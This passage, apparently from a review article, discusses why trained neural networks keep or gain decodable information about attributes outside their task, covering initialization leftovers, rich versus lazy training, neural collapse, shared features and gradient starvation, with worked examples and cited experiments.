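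Training made the target attribute more decodable, unless it was already perfectly decodable. The other attributes became less decodable but stayed above chance. As before training, they were most decodable in AlexNet's last convolutional layer and less so in each fully connected layer. These results are expected if the other attributes are left over from the input and the starting weights, and training removes part of that information.

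Two choices in the experiment may have increased the suppression. The fully connected layers were narrow, and Hermann and Lampinen kept the version of each network that did best on a validation set. The validation images included values of the irrelevant attributes that were absent from the training images. For example, a colour classifier might be tested on triangles after training only on other shapes. Selecting networks this way favours versions that respond less to the irrelevant attributes.

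In another experiment, Hermann and Lampinen trained a small network on strings of 32 bits. Half of each string encoded a feature that a linear probe could compute, and the other half encoded a feature that required combining bits non-linearly. A probe could decode the linear feature from the last hidden layer with fairly high accuracy, even when the feature had no relation to the label. A probe could also recover individual bits about 80% of the time from the half whose feature was uninformative. But it could reliably decode the non-linear feature only when the network was using that feature to predict the label, and non-linear probes did little better. Leftover information therefore seems to consist mostly of simple properties of the input, and more complex ones may need training to become decodable.

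The starting weights also clearly affected the trained image networks. By the correlation measure, a network trained on one attribute resembled an untrained network more than it resembled a network trained on a different attribute.

In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) report a result that seems to conflict with this. They compared 162 vision models on 22,248 photographs, broke down each model's pattern of similarities between images into 50 dimensions, and scored how consistently each dimension recurred in the other models. High-scoring dimensions tended to group images by the kind of object shown, such as animals or food. Untrained networks, random noise and raw pixels all scored close to the minimum.

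The difference probably comes from the training. Hermann and Lampinen's networks had narrow tasks with nothing in common, whereas most of Mahner and colleagues' models had learned from large and varied sets of photographs. Mahner and colleagues' method also gives more weight to the properties along which a model's representations differ most. An untrained network could encode whether a photograph shows an animal even if this isn't one of its main dimensions, so a probe might still succeed when the score is low.

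### Rich and lazy training

A linear network shows why training might leave an irrelevant attribute in place. Let $u_j$ be the vector of weights from input $x_j$ to the hidden units. The hidden representation is $z=\sum_j u_j x_j$, and the output is $c\cdot z$, where $c$ contains the output weights. Suppose $x_j$ has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, and is independent of the label and the other inputs. It can then only add noise to the prediction, and it increases the expected squared error by

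$$(c\cdot u_j)^2\,\sigma^2$$

The gradient of this expression with respect to $u_j$ points along $c$. Gradient descent therefore changes $u_j$ only in that direction, and stops changing it once $c\cdot u_j=0$. With 100 hidden units, $u_j$ has 100 dimensions, and at any moment training changes it along only one of them. The output then no longer depends on $x_j$, but a probe can still read $x_j$ from the other 99.

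*Emergent Riemannian geometry over learning discrete computations on continuous manifolds* (Brandon, Chadwick and Pellegrino, 2025) works out the whole course of training for a similar case. A linear network received the sines and cosines of two angles and learned to detect when both angles were between 0° and 180°. Only the sines are correlated with this label. Under the paper's assumptions about the starting weights, the weights on the sines grow together and the weights on the cosines don't change.

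In non-linear networks, the amount that training removes depends on how far the hidden weights move, which depends on how large they were at the start. *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* (Flesch, Saxe and Summerfield, 2022) describes two regimes. In *lazy training*, the starting weights are large, the hidden representation hardly changes, and the network learns mainly by adjusting its output weights. In *rich training*, the starting weights are small, and the hidden units change substantially to suit the task.

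Large starting weights make the output sensitive to small changes. Slight changes to thousands of weights add up, so the network can fit the labels while its hidden layer stays almost random. Small starting weights produce an output near zero and have to grow a lot before the network can fit anything. The scale of the starting weights therefore has a large effect on how training changes a network, although it made little difference to Baek and colleagues' untrained networks.

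In the lazy limit, the leftover explanation is exactly right, because a probe on the hidden layer gives the same result before and after training. Flesch and colleagues compared lazy and rich training in a network that received images of a blurred blob. The blob's horizontal and vertical positions each took five values, and the context determined which position the network had to report. After lazy training, the hidden layer reproduced the full grid of positions. After rich training, it compressed whichever position was irrelevant in that context.

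Brandon and colleagues found the same difference in a non-linear network trained to detect whether exactly one of the two angles was between 0° and 180°. After rich training, the network ignored the irrelevant cosines, whereas after lazy training, its hidden layer still contained a nearly random projection of every input.

Most practical networks fall between these extremes. In *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy*, Chou, Le and colleagues (2025) argue that even a single scale from lazy to rich is too coarse, because networks can change their representations in different ways that all count as rich. Knowing that training was rich is therefore not enough to determine which attributes it suppressed.

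### How rich training compresses irrelevant directions

*Geometric compression of invariant manifolds in neural nets* (Paccolat, Petrini and colleagues, 2021) calculates how much a network suppresses irrelevant inputs in a simple case called the stripe model. Each input is a point in $d$ dimensions whose coordinates are drawn from a normal distribution. The label depends only on the first coordinate, $x_1$, so the other $d-1$ coordinates are irrelevant. The label is negative if $x_1$ is between −0.3 and about 1.19 and positive otherwise, so the negative points form a stripe.

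The network has one hidden layer of 10,000 ReLU units. To control the regime, Paccolat and colleagues subtract the network's initial output and multiply what remains by a constant $\alpha$:

$$F(x)=\alpha\,\bigl(f(x)-f_0(x)\bigr)$$

Training has to bring $F$ to about 1 or −1 on each training point. If $\alpha$ is very large, tiny changes in the weights are enough, and training is lazy. If $\alpha$ is very small, the weights must grow a lot, and training is rich.

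Early in rich training, all the training points push on the weights. For a given hidden unit, the pushes on its $x_1$ weight mostly agree, because $x_1$ is related to the label. The pushes on its other weights point in random directions and nearly cancel. With $p$ training points, the cancellation leaves a remainder of about $1/\sqrt{p}$ of the size of the push on the $x_1$ weight. All the weights then grow exponentially at the same rate, but the irrelevant ones are smaller by this factor. The ratio of relevant to irrelevant weights therefore levels off at

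$$\Lambda\sim\sqrt{p}$$

With 10,000 training points, the network ends up on the order of 100 times more sensitive to $x_1$ than to any other coordinate. Simulations confirmed the square-root relationship. In lazy training, the weights kept their original random directions and there was no compression.

The compression lets the network learn from much less data. Paccolat and colleagues predict that the test error falls as $p^{-d/(3d-2)}$ in lazy training and as $p^{-(2d-1)/(3d-2)}$ in rich training. In ten dimensions, halving the error takes about seven times as much data in the lazy regime but less than three times as much in the rich one. Lazy training did almost as well as rich training when they first compressed the irrelevant coordinates by hand, so the compression seems to account for most of the advantage.

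The irrelevant weights also grow, but less than the relevant ones, so the compression is only relative. If the ratio of relevant to irrelevant weights is 100, an irrelevant coordinate contributes about a ten-thousandth as much variance to the hidden activations as $x_1$ does. An ordinary probe, with limited data and often a penalty on large weights, would probably read that coordinate less well than before training. This would not prove that the information is gone, because a probe with unlimited data and precision could still read it by using very large weights.

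This analysis also covers only irrelevant coordinates, or fixed weighted sums of them. Petrini (2023), in *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks*, found that fully connected networks can learn to ignore these but may do poorly at ignoring rotations and smooth distortions of an image, which no fixed weighted sum of pixels captures. Convolutional networks are better suited to ignoring such changes. How much of an irrelevant attribute survives may therefore depend on how easily the architecture can ignore it.

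### The dispute over the information bottleneck

In 2017, Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby made a stronger proposal, that deep networks generally compress away information they don't need to predict the label as they learn their task. In the researchers' framework, the *information bottleneck*, a good representation $Z$ carries much information about the label $Y$ and little about the input $X$. The framework measures both with mutual information, $I(Z;Y)$ and $I(X;Z)$, which is how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about the other. If the claim held for networks in general, leftover attributes should mostly disappear during training.

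Andrew Saxe and colleagues disputed how general this compression is. As Paccolat and colleagues summarise the problem, information is ill-defined in a deterministic network, and the conclusions can depend on the architecture and on how researchers estimate the information. If a network gives each of 1,000 equally likely inputs a different activation vector, the vector identifies the input exactly, and $I(X;Z)$ is $\log_2 1000\approx 10$ bits. If the vectors are all different both before and after training, this value doesn't change, even if training has moved some of them very close together.

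To get an estimate that changes, researchers can sort the activations into bins and treat activations in the same bin as identical. The estimate then depends on the bins and on the type of unit. Suppose a unit's activations must lie between −1 and 1, and the bins are 0.1 wide. Before training, the activations are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, so they fill ten bins and the estimate is about 3.3 bits. Training makes the weights larger, which pushes nearly all the activations close to −1 or 1. They now fill two bins, and the estimate falls to at most one bit, although every input still has its own activation. A ReLU unit has no upper limit, so the same growth in its weights would spread the activations over more bins and could raise the estimate.

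Paccolat and colleagues' ratio of weights avoids this problem because it measures sensitivity to a direction rather than total information. Probe accuracy also depends on the choice of probe and training data, but this choice is at least explicit. Hermann and Lampinen's probe results support a weaker claim than Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's, since training made irrelevant attributes less decodable without eliminating them.

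### How much information the task requires

*Bayes-Sufficient Representations in Supervised Learning* (Sevetlidis, 2026) shows that what a network needs to keep, and therefore what counts as extra, depends on the loss as well as on the data. The paper calls a representation *Bayes-sufficient* if some classifier could use it to make the best possible predictions under the given loss. A representation is *Bayes-minimal* if it also contains nothing beyond what those predictions require.

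Suppose a network estimates that one patient has a 55% chance of a disease and another has a 95% chance. If the loss only counts wrong yes-or-no answers, the best answer is "yes" for both, and a Bayes-minimal representation would not distinguish them. Under log loss, which scores the predicted probabilities, the representation must distinguish them. Developers usually train classifiers with log loss even when they only want a yes-or-no answer. The training objective may therefore require an attribute that affects how certain the label is but not the final decision.

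A sufficient representation may contain extra information. Adding an irrelevant attribute to it leaves it sufficient, though no longer minimal.

Sevetlidis tested how much extra information networks keep, using artificial data with two hidden variables. The variable $S$ was −1 or +1 and determined which label was more likely. The variable $T$ had five values and determined how certain the label was, from 55% to 95%. Together they gave ten probability levels. The network's input was a list of numbers that contained a strong signal for $S$, weaker signals for $T$, and noise.

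He trained some networks to predict the more likely label, for which $S$ is enough, and others to predict the probability, which also requires $T$. Each type had a narrow or a wide representation. He then trained probes on them and on a wide random network, and averaged the results over 30 runs:

| Network | Probe accuracy on $S$ | Probe accuracy on $T$ | Probe accuracy on probability level |
|---|---|---|---|
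| Random, wide | 86.0% | 34.7% | 31.7% |
| Trained on label, narrow | 100.0% | 20.0% | 21.2% |
| Trained on label, wide | 100.0% | 31.3% | 37.3% |
| Trained on probability, narrow | 99.9% | 27.6% | 47.7% |
| Trained on probability, wide | 100.0% | 47.6% | 57.6% |

Guessing would give 20% accuracy for $T$ and 10% for the probability level. Knowing $S$ perfectly and nothing else would give 20% for the probability level. The narrow network trained on the label hardly beat this, so it had discarded almost everything but $S$. Training on probabilities raised accuracy on the probability level by 26.6 points in narrow networks and 20.3 points in wide ones. Widening the network trained on the label raised that accuracy by 16.1 points, although the task required no more information.

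A comparison with the random network helps explain this last gain. After training on the label, a probe on the wide network predicted $T$ slightly less accurately than a probe on the random network did. Probe accuracy on the probability level rose from 31.7% to 37.3%, but better decoding of $S$ explains most or all of that rise. A probe can only get the level right if it gets $S$ right, and training raised accuracy on $S$ from 86% to 100%. Dividing 31.7% by 86% gives 37%, almost exactly the accuracy after training. So the wide network seems to have kept information about $T$ that a random layer would also have passed on, while the narrow one lost it. Only the wide network trained on probabilities made $T$ clearly more decodable than the random network did, and its task required $T$.

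Sevetlidis repeated the comparison on photographs of 277 species from 40 biological families, taken from iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife images. He started from a smaller relative of ResNet-50 that had been trained on ImageNet. Before further training, a linear probe on this network identified the species with 46.2% accuracy. After he trained the network to predict the family, the probe's accuracy fell to 42.9% with a representation of 512 numbers and to 31.5% with one of 64.

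Species determines family, so some of this accuracy comes from the family label. But each species had the same number of photographs, so knowing only the family would let someone name the right species at most $40/277=14.4\%$ of the time. The family classifiers encoded much more about species than that. Species had been even more decodable before training, so this extra information need not have come from the training on families.

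However, the pixels and random weights alone could not have produced this result, since a probe on a wide random network identified the species only 4.9% of the time. Most of the species information that the family classifiers retained came from training on ImageNet, which supports the earlier rule of comparing a network with its state at the start of the task being studied.

The leftover explanation works best for attributes that are simple to compute from the input, such as colour, and for networks that are wide or whose hidden weights barely changed in training. But an attribute that is only left over can't be easier to decode after training than before. If a probe does better on the trained network and the label can't explain the gain, training must have made the attribute easier to decode by rearranging the information.

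## Attributes built from the same features as the task

A network trained to classify gender might measure jaw width, brow height and skin texture. If these measurements also differ between races, training on gender could make race easier to decode, even if gender and race are uncorrelated. Song and Shmatikov suspect that this is unavoidable for some tasks, and suggest that there may be no set of features that reveals a person's gender accurately without also revealing their race or identity.

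### The argument and its premises

If a network needs certain intermediate features to do its task, and the attribute is a simple function of those features, then any layer that carries the features also reveals the attribute.

The first premise is often too strong, because a network can usually do the same task in several ways. In the earlier task, a network detects whether exactly one of two on-off inputs, $a$ and $b$, is on. A "counting" network could compute $a+b$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(a+b-1)$ in its hidden units, then subtract twice the second from the first. A "difference" network could instead compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-b)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)$, then add them.

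| Inputs $a$, $b$ | Hidden units, counting network | Hidden units, difference network | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

Both networks are always right, but they encode different attributes. When only one input is on, a probe can identify which one from the difference network but not from the counting network. A probe can distinguish "both on" from "both off" in the counting network but not in the difference network, which merges the two cases. The task requires neither distinction, so the attributes that become decodable depend on which solution gradient descent finds.

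Whether the second premise holds depends on the probe, since a function that is simple for a network with two hidden layers may be impossible for a linear probe to compute. The argument also requires that the features still be present at the layer the probe reads, and that the attribute was harder to decode before training.

Song and Shmatikov's suggestion that gender and race unavoidably share features can't be true of every layer. A network could reduce its representation to a single bit, the predicted gender, which reveals race no better than gender itself does. If the sharing is unavoidable, it occurs in earlier layers.

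### Gender classifiers trained on a single race

Song and Shmatikov trained gender classifiers on UTKFace, a set of face photographs labelled with gender and race, using faces of only one race for each classifier. They then probed each classifier's representations of test faces from four races. The probe predicted race with 61.95% accuracy when the classifier was trained only on White faces, 61.99% for Black faces, 60.85% for Asian faces and 60.81% for Indian faces. Accuracy was 62.18% for the classifier trained on all races, and always guessing the most common race would have given 42.52%.

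Correlation between race and gender in the training data can't explain this. When everyone in the training set is White, race doesn't vary, so it can't correlate with gender, and separating the races could not have helped the network fit its training labels. The probe also can't have relied on gender alone, because gender predicts race in this dataset with at most about 46% accuracy.

However, the experiment doesn't rule out correlations between gender and the visible traits that distinguish races. Skin tone, for example, also varies among White people. If the women in the photographs had lighter skin on average than the men, or wore more make-up, a network trained only on White faces could have learned to measure skin tone, and a probe could then use that measurement to predict race.

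Leftover information could also produce these results. If most of the information about race passes from the pixels through the layers regardless of training, changing the training faces should have little effect. The probe lost at most 1.4 points, even though each single-race classifier presumably also had less than half as much training data, as no race makes up more than 43% of the dataset. With about 4,600 test images, each score has a standard error of about 0.7 points, so the differences between the four classifiers could be sampling error.

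Testing the probe on an untrained classifier, a baseline that is missing here, could distinguish the two explanations. A score near 61% would mean that training added almost nothing, while a score near 45% would mean that training on one race had produced features that separate all four. The published abstract describes the classifier as recognising races absent from its training data. This makes the result sound stranger than it is, because the probe learned the racial categories from labelled faces of all four races, and the classifier only had to supply measurements on which those faces differ.

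### Comparing the layers of two networks

Song and Shmatikov looked for shared features more directly by comparing a gender classifier, layer by layer, with a network trained to predict race from the same photographs. They used *linear centred kernel alignment* (CKA), a score that Simon Kornblith and colleagues proposed in 2019.

Let $X$ be a table of activations from one layer, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, and let $Y$ be the same for a layer of the other network. After shifting every column to have mean zero, the score is

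$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\lVert Y^{\top}X\rVert^{2}}{\lVert X^{\top}X\rVert\;\lVert Y^{\top}Y\rVert}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of a table's squared entries. The same number comes from calculating how similar every pair of inputs is in each layer, then measuring how well the two sets of similarities agree. The layers can therefore have different widths, and nobody has to match up their units. The score is 1 if one layer is a rotated and uniformly rescaled copy of the other, and 0 if no unit in one is correlated with any unit in the other.

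The lower layers of the gender and race networks became similar very early in training, while the lower layers of one had little in common with the upper layers of the other. When Song and Shmatikov repeated the comparison on FaceScrub, with one network predicting gender and the other identity, even the upper layers were similar. One would expect this if a network that recognises a person also encodes that person's gender.

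A high CKA score doesn't show that two layers encode the same attributes, because the features with the most variance dominate it. Suppose $a$, $b$ and $c$ are independent features with variance 1. One layer has the activations $10a$ and $b$, and another has $10a$ and $c$. Their CKA is

$$\frac{100^2}{100^2+1}\approx 0.9999$$

yet a probe can read $b$ perfectly from one layer and not at all from the other. A low score is equally inconclusive. Layers with the activations $(a,b)$ and $(10a,b)$ encode exactly the same features, but their CKA is only 0.71.

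Hermann and Lampinen observed the first problem in trained networks. Their similarity measure also works from pairs of inputs. By this measure, a network trained to report both an easy and a hard feature closely resembled one trained to report only the easy feature, even though the first network also had to represent the hard feature.

Two trained networks can also be similar for reasons other than their training. In Hermann and Lampinen's experiments, untrained image networks were almost as similar to each other (0.619) as networks trained to recognise shapes (0.624), and more similar than networks trained to recognise textures (0.408). So the similarity that Song and Shmatikov found between lower layers early in training may have been there before training began.

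Networks trained on different tasks could still converge on the same edge and colour detectors in their lower layers, despite the earlier finding that trained networks resembled untrained ones more than networks trained on a different task. That comparison covered only upper layers and unrelated tasks. It does show that convergence need not extend to the upper layers, where Song and Shmatikov detected race with a probe.

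Mahner and colleagues found more agreement among the final hidden layers of networks trained on large collections of photographs. The most widely shared dimensions scored up to 0.54 on their measure of agreement, while repeated analyses of the same model typically scored 0.84. Differences in architecture, training objective and training data did not explain which dimensions recurred. Most dimensions specific to one model made little sense to people, who rated 78% of the least shared group as uninterpretable. Models therefore seem to share a core set of features but also learn many others that neither the images nor the task determines.

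### Position and size in object classifiers

A network that classifies objects can also encode their position, even though its answer should not depend on where the object is. Neuroscientists tested this with 5,760 images of 64 computer-generated objects, such as cars, chairs and animals, each placed on an unrelated photograph with a random position, size and pose. In the brains of monkeys, the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, encoded all of these properties more explicitly than an earlier stage did. An artificial network trained to categorise objects showed the same pattern, and its top hidden layer gave the best decoding of every property they tested.

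A network may learn an attribute beyond its task because the attribute can be computed from the same features as the task. On a plain background, the position of a bright object is roughly a weighted average of pixel positions. In a cluttered street scene, no such average locates the car, because most of the pixels belong to other things. Once a network has detectors for wheels and windscreens, a probe can locate the car from where those detectors respond.

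The rise in decoding accuracy from layer to layer is a difference between layers of a trained network, so it doesn't replace an untrained baseline, which would compare the same layer before and after training. It still suggests that training had an effect, because accuracy fell in the upper layers of Hermann and Lampinen's untrained AlexNet, though that may be because those layers were narrow.

### Sex, age and pose in face identification

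Face-identification networks learn to recognise who is in a photograph, and a person's identity determines their sex in the labels. A network that recognises people it has seen will therefore encode sex even if the two tasks share no features below the last layer. Pose is a better test of shared features because the same person may face in any direction.

Dhar, Bansal and colleagues (2019), in *How are attributes expressed in face DCNNs?*, studied a ResNet-101 and an Inception-ResNet, both trained only to identify people. To estimate how much each layer revealed about sex, age and yaw (how far the head is turned to the side), they trained a small network on the layer's activations. They called the resulting estimate of mutual information *expressivity*. The attribute values came from another face-analysis network, so the scores partly reflect agreement with that network's predictions.

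In the raw image and the shallower layers, expressivity was high for yaw, sex and age and lowest for identity. By the final layer, it was high for identity and age, and had fallen to its lowest values for yaw and sex. Dhar and colleagues warn that most people were each photographed over a short period, so identity may largely determine age in these images.

Dhar and colleagues also report that the expressivity of yaw, sex and age in the final layer peaked within the first 25,000 training steps for the ResNet and the first 40,000 for the Inception-ResNet, then declined. Their measurements for age don't quite fit this, since they rise from 1.22 at 50,000 steps to 1.39 at 100,000 before falling to 1.19 at 200,000. The expressivity of yaw declined most, and a linear probe's average error in estimating yaw grew from 9.4 degrees at 25,000 steps to 11.65 at 200,000.

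An early peak fits the idea of shared features. A network might first build general detectors for parts of the face, which also reveal where the head is pointing, and later learn to ignore changes in pose because they make people harder to recognise. But the early rise is hard to interpret because these networks had already trained on ImageNet before training on faces, and their representations at that point had 2,048 or 1,536 numbers instead of the 512 in the final layer of the face network. Dhar and colleagues measured the raw image, but not a network with random weights.

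They conclude that age is the most important of the three attributes for recognising identity and yaw the least. However, they measured only how much information the layers contain about each attribute, not how much the network uses it.

Diniz and Schwartz (2021), in *Face Attributes as Cues for Deep Face Recognition Understanding*, predicted face attributes from the hidden layers of networks optimised for identification. The predictions were less than 3 percentage points less accurate than those of networks trained for the attributes themselves. That comparison gives a ceiling for accuracy but doesn't show how well the attributes could be predicted from an untrained network. Some of these attributes, like sex, are also determined by the person's identity.

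### Finer classes and neural collapse

One theory predicts that attributes that vary within a class disappear from a classifier's representations by the end of training. In 2020, Papyan and colleagues found that if training continues after a classifier stops making mistakes on its training data, the last-layer representations of all the training examples in a class converge towards a single point. The points for different classes end up equally far apart. The researchers called this *neural collapse*. If the collapse were complete, a probe on that layer could recover nothing about a training example except its label.

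Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, tested whether a network trained on coarse classes still represents the finer classes within them. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, into five arbitrary pairs: airplanes with dogs, cars with frogs, birds with horses, cats with ships, and deer with trucks. They then trained ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, to predict only the pair.

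The representations collapsed into five clusters, but each contained two smaller clusters, corresponding to the original classes, that were still there after 1,000 passes through the training data. To recover the ten classes without their labels, Yang and colleagues projected each of the five clusters into two dimensions, used an algorithm to split it in two, and trained a linear probe to predict the resulting ten groups. The probe assigned over 93% of new photographs to the right original class, about the same accuracy as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten classes.

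Yang and colleagues had to match the ten groups to class names, and they reported the best match. There were only 32 possible matches, so choosing the best one can't explain such a high score. Identifying only the pair would give 50%. They compared the result with networks trained on the ten classes but did not report an untrained baseline alongside it. Still, random weights could hardly match the accuracy of full training, so this is strong evidence that a network learned a distinction that was not in its labels.

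The result is compatible with neural collapse because collapse concerns relative distances. Suppose the centres of two clusters are 1 unit apart, the two subclasses within a cluster are 0.02 apart, and the examples of each subclass vary by 0.002. Each cluster is almost a point compared with the distance between clusters, but its subclasses are ten times as far apart as the spread within each, so a probe can separate them easily. The usual mathematical explanation of neural collapse can't predict this structure, because it treats each example's representation as a quantity that training can set freely, regardless of the input.

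Researchers also disagree about whether neural collapse extends beyond the training data. Yang and colleagues cite one study that found it only on training examples and another that found it on new examples and even new classes. Researchers score probes on held-out inputs, so collapse on the training set alone would not guarantee that an attribute is hidden.

Yang and colleagues also proved that subclasses can become separate in a small network with one hidden layer. Its inputs come from four clusters whose centres are at right angles to each other. Clusters 1 and 2 have the label $+1$, and clusters 3 and 4 have the label $-1$. For small inputs, each hidden unit applies the function $z^3/3$ to its weighted sum $z$, and the output is the sum of the hidden activations. After training, the hidden representations of two inputs from cluster 1 are much more similar than those of one input from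 cluster 1 and one from cluster 2.

The mechanism is easiest to see without the noise in the inputs. Let $r_p$ be a hidden unit's weighted sum for the centre of cluster $p$, whose label is $y_p$. Since the slope of $z^3/3$ is $z^2$, each step of gradient descent changes $r_p$ in proportion to

$$y_p\,r_p^{2}$$

If a unit starts with $r_1=0.02$ and $r_2=0.01$, its response to cluster 1 at first grows four times as fast as its response to cluster 2, and the gap keeps widening. Other units start with a larger response to cluster 2. Training therefore produces some units that respond mainly to cluster 1 and others that respond mainly to cluster 2, even though both clusters have the same label. If the hidden units were linear, each step would change both responses equally, so the units would not specialise in this way.

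The theorem applies only when the number of input dimensions is much larger than the cube of the number of training examples, so 100 examples would need far more than a million dimensions. In experiments, Yang and colleagues found the smaller clusters in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG, another image network, and how clear the clusters were depended on training settings such as the learning rate. VGG must also have learned to recognise both airplanes and dogs, so it may have merged them before its last layer.

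Sevetlidis found less evidence of new distinctions in his wildlife networks, which had already trained on ImageNet. Training on biological families made species slightly harder to decode. Training on genera, the level between family and species, raised species accuracy from 46.2% to 49.1%. But it also raised genus accuracy from 62.4% to 69.9%, and a probe that gets more genera right should also get more species right. Species accuracy fell from 74% of genus accuracy before this training to 70% afterwards, so the network doesn't seem to have become better at telling apart species of the same genus.

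### When sharing is more likely

Yang and colleagues paired classes arbitrarily, which probably made a large difference. Airplanes and dogs share almost nothing that cars, frogs and horses lack, so a network can hardly recognise the pair without recognising each class separately. Two species of the same family share many visible traits that a network can use instead.

Yang and colleagues tested this with CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes come in 20 natural groups of five. A ResNet-18 trained on the natural groups mixed bicycles with motorcycles and crabs with lobsters, but kept bicycles and motorcycles apart from buses, trains and pickup trucks. When they assigned the classes to 20 groups at random, the classes within each group were much better separated. The images and architecture were the same, so the difference came from the grouping. However, the evidence consists of two-dimensional plots,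 and without an untrained baseline it doesn't show whether random groups enhanced the distinctions or natural groups suppressed them.

Song and Shmatikov had already conjectured that classes containing many different kinds of input lead to overlearning, because a network may need a more complex solution for them, whose features also serve other purposes. To test this, they trained one gender classifier on photographs of 50 people and another on the same number of photographs of 500 people. The first classifier's representations stayed closer to their random starting point.

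But they measured only how far the representations had moved, not what a probe could decode from them, and representations can move a long way when a network suppresses attributes. The classifier with 50 people may also have had an easier task, since it was trained on about ten times as many photographs of each person and could fit the labels by recognising a few faces. It might then have stopped changing sooner, whether or not the other classifier's features were more general. Probing both classifiers for race before and after training would test the conjecture.

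Training on many tasks at once should also encourage sharing. Suppose a network must report both the sum and the difference of an object's width and height from the same layer. Adding these two outputs and halving the result gives the width, so a linear probe can read the width from that layer even though no task required it. More generally, if the outputs are weighted sums of $k$ underlying features, and $k$ of those outputs are linearly independent, a linear probe can recover every feature and any attribute that is a weighted sum of the features. A single output guarantees only that one weighted sum can be recovered. Each yes-or-no task provides less information, but every additional one narrows down the possible values of the features.

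ImageNet training, with its thousand classes, is close to this situation, which may be why it made wildlife species so much easier to decode in Sevetlidis's experiment. Some of this gain may have come from the many kinds of animals among ImageNet's own classes.

How well an attribute can be decoded also depends on the layer, because earlier layers have had less opportunity to combine features into an answer. In Dhar and colleagues' ResNet-101, the linear probe's error for yaw was 8.6 degrees in one of the later convolutional layers and about 11.6 degrees in the last two layers they tested. The true gap between the convolutional and final layers is probably larger, because the probe had only 3,000 training faces and would have overfitted more in the convolutional layer, which has about 2,000 activations per face, than in the final layer, which has 512. In the object classifier, however, the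 position of an object in a cluttered scene was easiest to decode from the top hidden layer, perhaps because finding the object takes most of the network's layers.

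## Attributes correlated with the label, and whether the network uses them

Learning an attribute lowers the loss only if it adds to what the network can already predict from its other features, so networks don't necessarily learn attributes in proportion to how well they predict the label. If a network can predict the label from an object's shape without error, colour can't lower the loss any further, even if it matches the label 90% of the time. A network may also learn a predictor that is easy to extract and never learn a better one.

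### When two attributes predict the same label

Hermann and Lampinen varied the correlations between the attributes of their coloured shapes. In one experiment, two attributes always went together. For example, every triangle might be red and every trapezoid orange, so a network could name the shape by recognising the colour alone.

The two attributes predicted the label equally well, but after training one was always much more decodable than the other. When shape and colour were paired, probes decoded colour from AlexNet almost perfectly, while shape became less decodable than in the untrained network in the last convolutional layer and the first fully connected layer. When shape and texture were paired, shape was more decodable, and texture became less decodable than before training in the last convolutional layer. The same attributes were more decodable in ResNet-50. Training can therefore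 make an attribute less decodable even when it predicts the label perfectly.

When two attributes both predicted the label, the trained network favoured the one that had been easier to decode before training. It favoured colour over shape, and shape over texture. Probing an untrained network takes little compute and may therefore be a useful way to forecast which of two good predictors the trained network will favour, although the evidence comes from only two pairs of attributes.

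Hermann and Lampinen trained and tested these probes on images in which the attributes varied independently. On the original training images, a probe for shape could have scored perfectly by detecting only colour, which would have hidden the suppression.

In another experiment, one attribute determined the label, and a second attribute matched it with a probability between 0.1 (no correlation) and 0.9. For example, at 0.5, half of the triangles were red and the rest had various other colours. Training generally reduced the second attribute's decodability or left it unchanged. The reduction was about as large at moderate correlations as with no correlation. Decodability rose only at 0.9, and the rise was slight.

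With seven equally common classes, a match probability of 0.5 corresponds to a Cramér's V of 0.42, and a probability of 0.9 corresponds to 0.88. The corrected estimate for age and mortality risk in Song and Shmatikov's Health data was also 0.42, so a correlation of that size doesn't necessarily mean that training made age more decodable. The comparison is loose because no single entry in a medical record determines mortality risk, so features related to age may have improved the Health network's predictions in a way that colour could not improve the predictions here.

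A network can favor an easy feature over a more reliable one. Hermann and Lampinen's 32-bit strings contained a hard feature, which required combining bits non-linearly and matched the label 90% of the time. When the easy feature matched the label 80% of the time, the network still favored it. The two features erred independently, so only the hard one was right in 18% of cases and only the easy one in 8%. The best strategy was therefore to follow the hard feature whenever they disagreed.

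The network had only 256 training examples, which may have favoured the easy feature. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a form of data compression, in which a complex feature is worth learning if it shortens the description of the labels by more bits than it adds to the description of the rule. The easy feature, which is right 80% of the time, leaves 0.72 bits of uncertainty per label, and the hard feature, which is right 90% of the time, leaves 0.47. Over 256 examples, the hard feature therefore saves about 65 bits. If its rule takes more than 65 extra bits to describe, the easy feature gives the shorter total description. With ten times as many examples, the saving would be about 650 bits.

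The theory therefore predicts that networks will move from simple to complex features as their training data grows. Marty and colleagues found this progression on a partly artificial benchmark.

### How one feature starves another

Compression describes what an ideal learner would prefer, but not how gradient descent comes to prefer it. In 2021, Mohammad Pezeshki and colleagues described a mechanism called *gradient starvation*. Once a network can classify an example correctly with one feature, that example has almost no further effect on the weights, so the network stops strengthening other features that would also have helped. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (Yunis, 2026) gives the example of photographs in which cows always stand on grass. If the network can identify the photographs by the grass, training does little to teach it what a cow looks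 like.

A model with two features shows the effect in numbers. Let the label $y$ be 1 or −1, and let the model compute the score $f=w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ and predict its sign. Under log loss, gradient descent changes each weight at the rate

$$\frac{dw_i}{dt}=q\,y\,x_i,\qquad q=\frac{1}{1+e^{yf}}$$

where $q$ is the probability that the model assigns to the wrong label. Suppose that $x_1=2y$ and $x_2=0.5y$ on every example. Either feature determines the label, but the strong one, $x_1$, has four times the amplitude of the weak one. Both weights start at zero, so $q$ starts at 50%. The table gives the weak feature's contribution to the score in the direction of the right label, which is $y\,w_2x_2$.

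| Training time | Probability of the wrong label, both features present | Weak feature's contribution, both present | Weak feature's contribution, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 10 | 2.5% | 0.22 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.24% | 0.36 | 3.13 |

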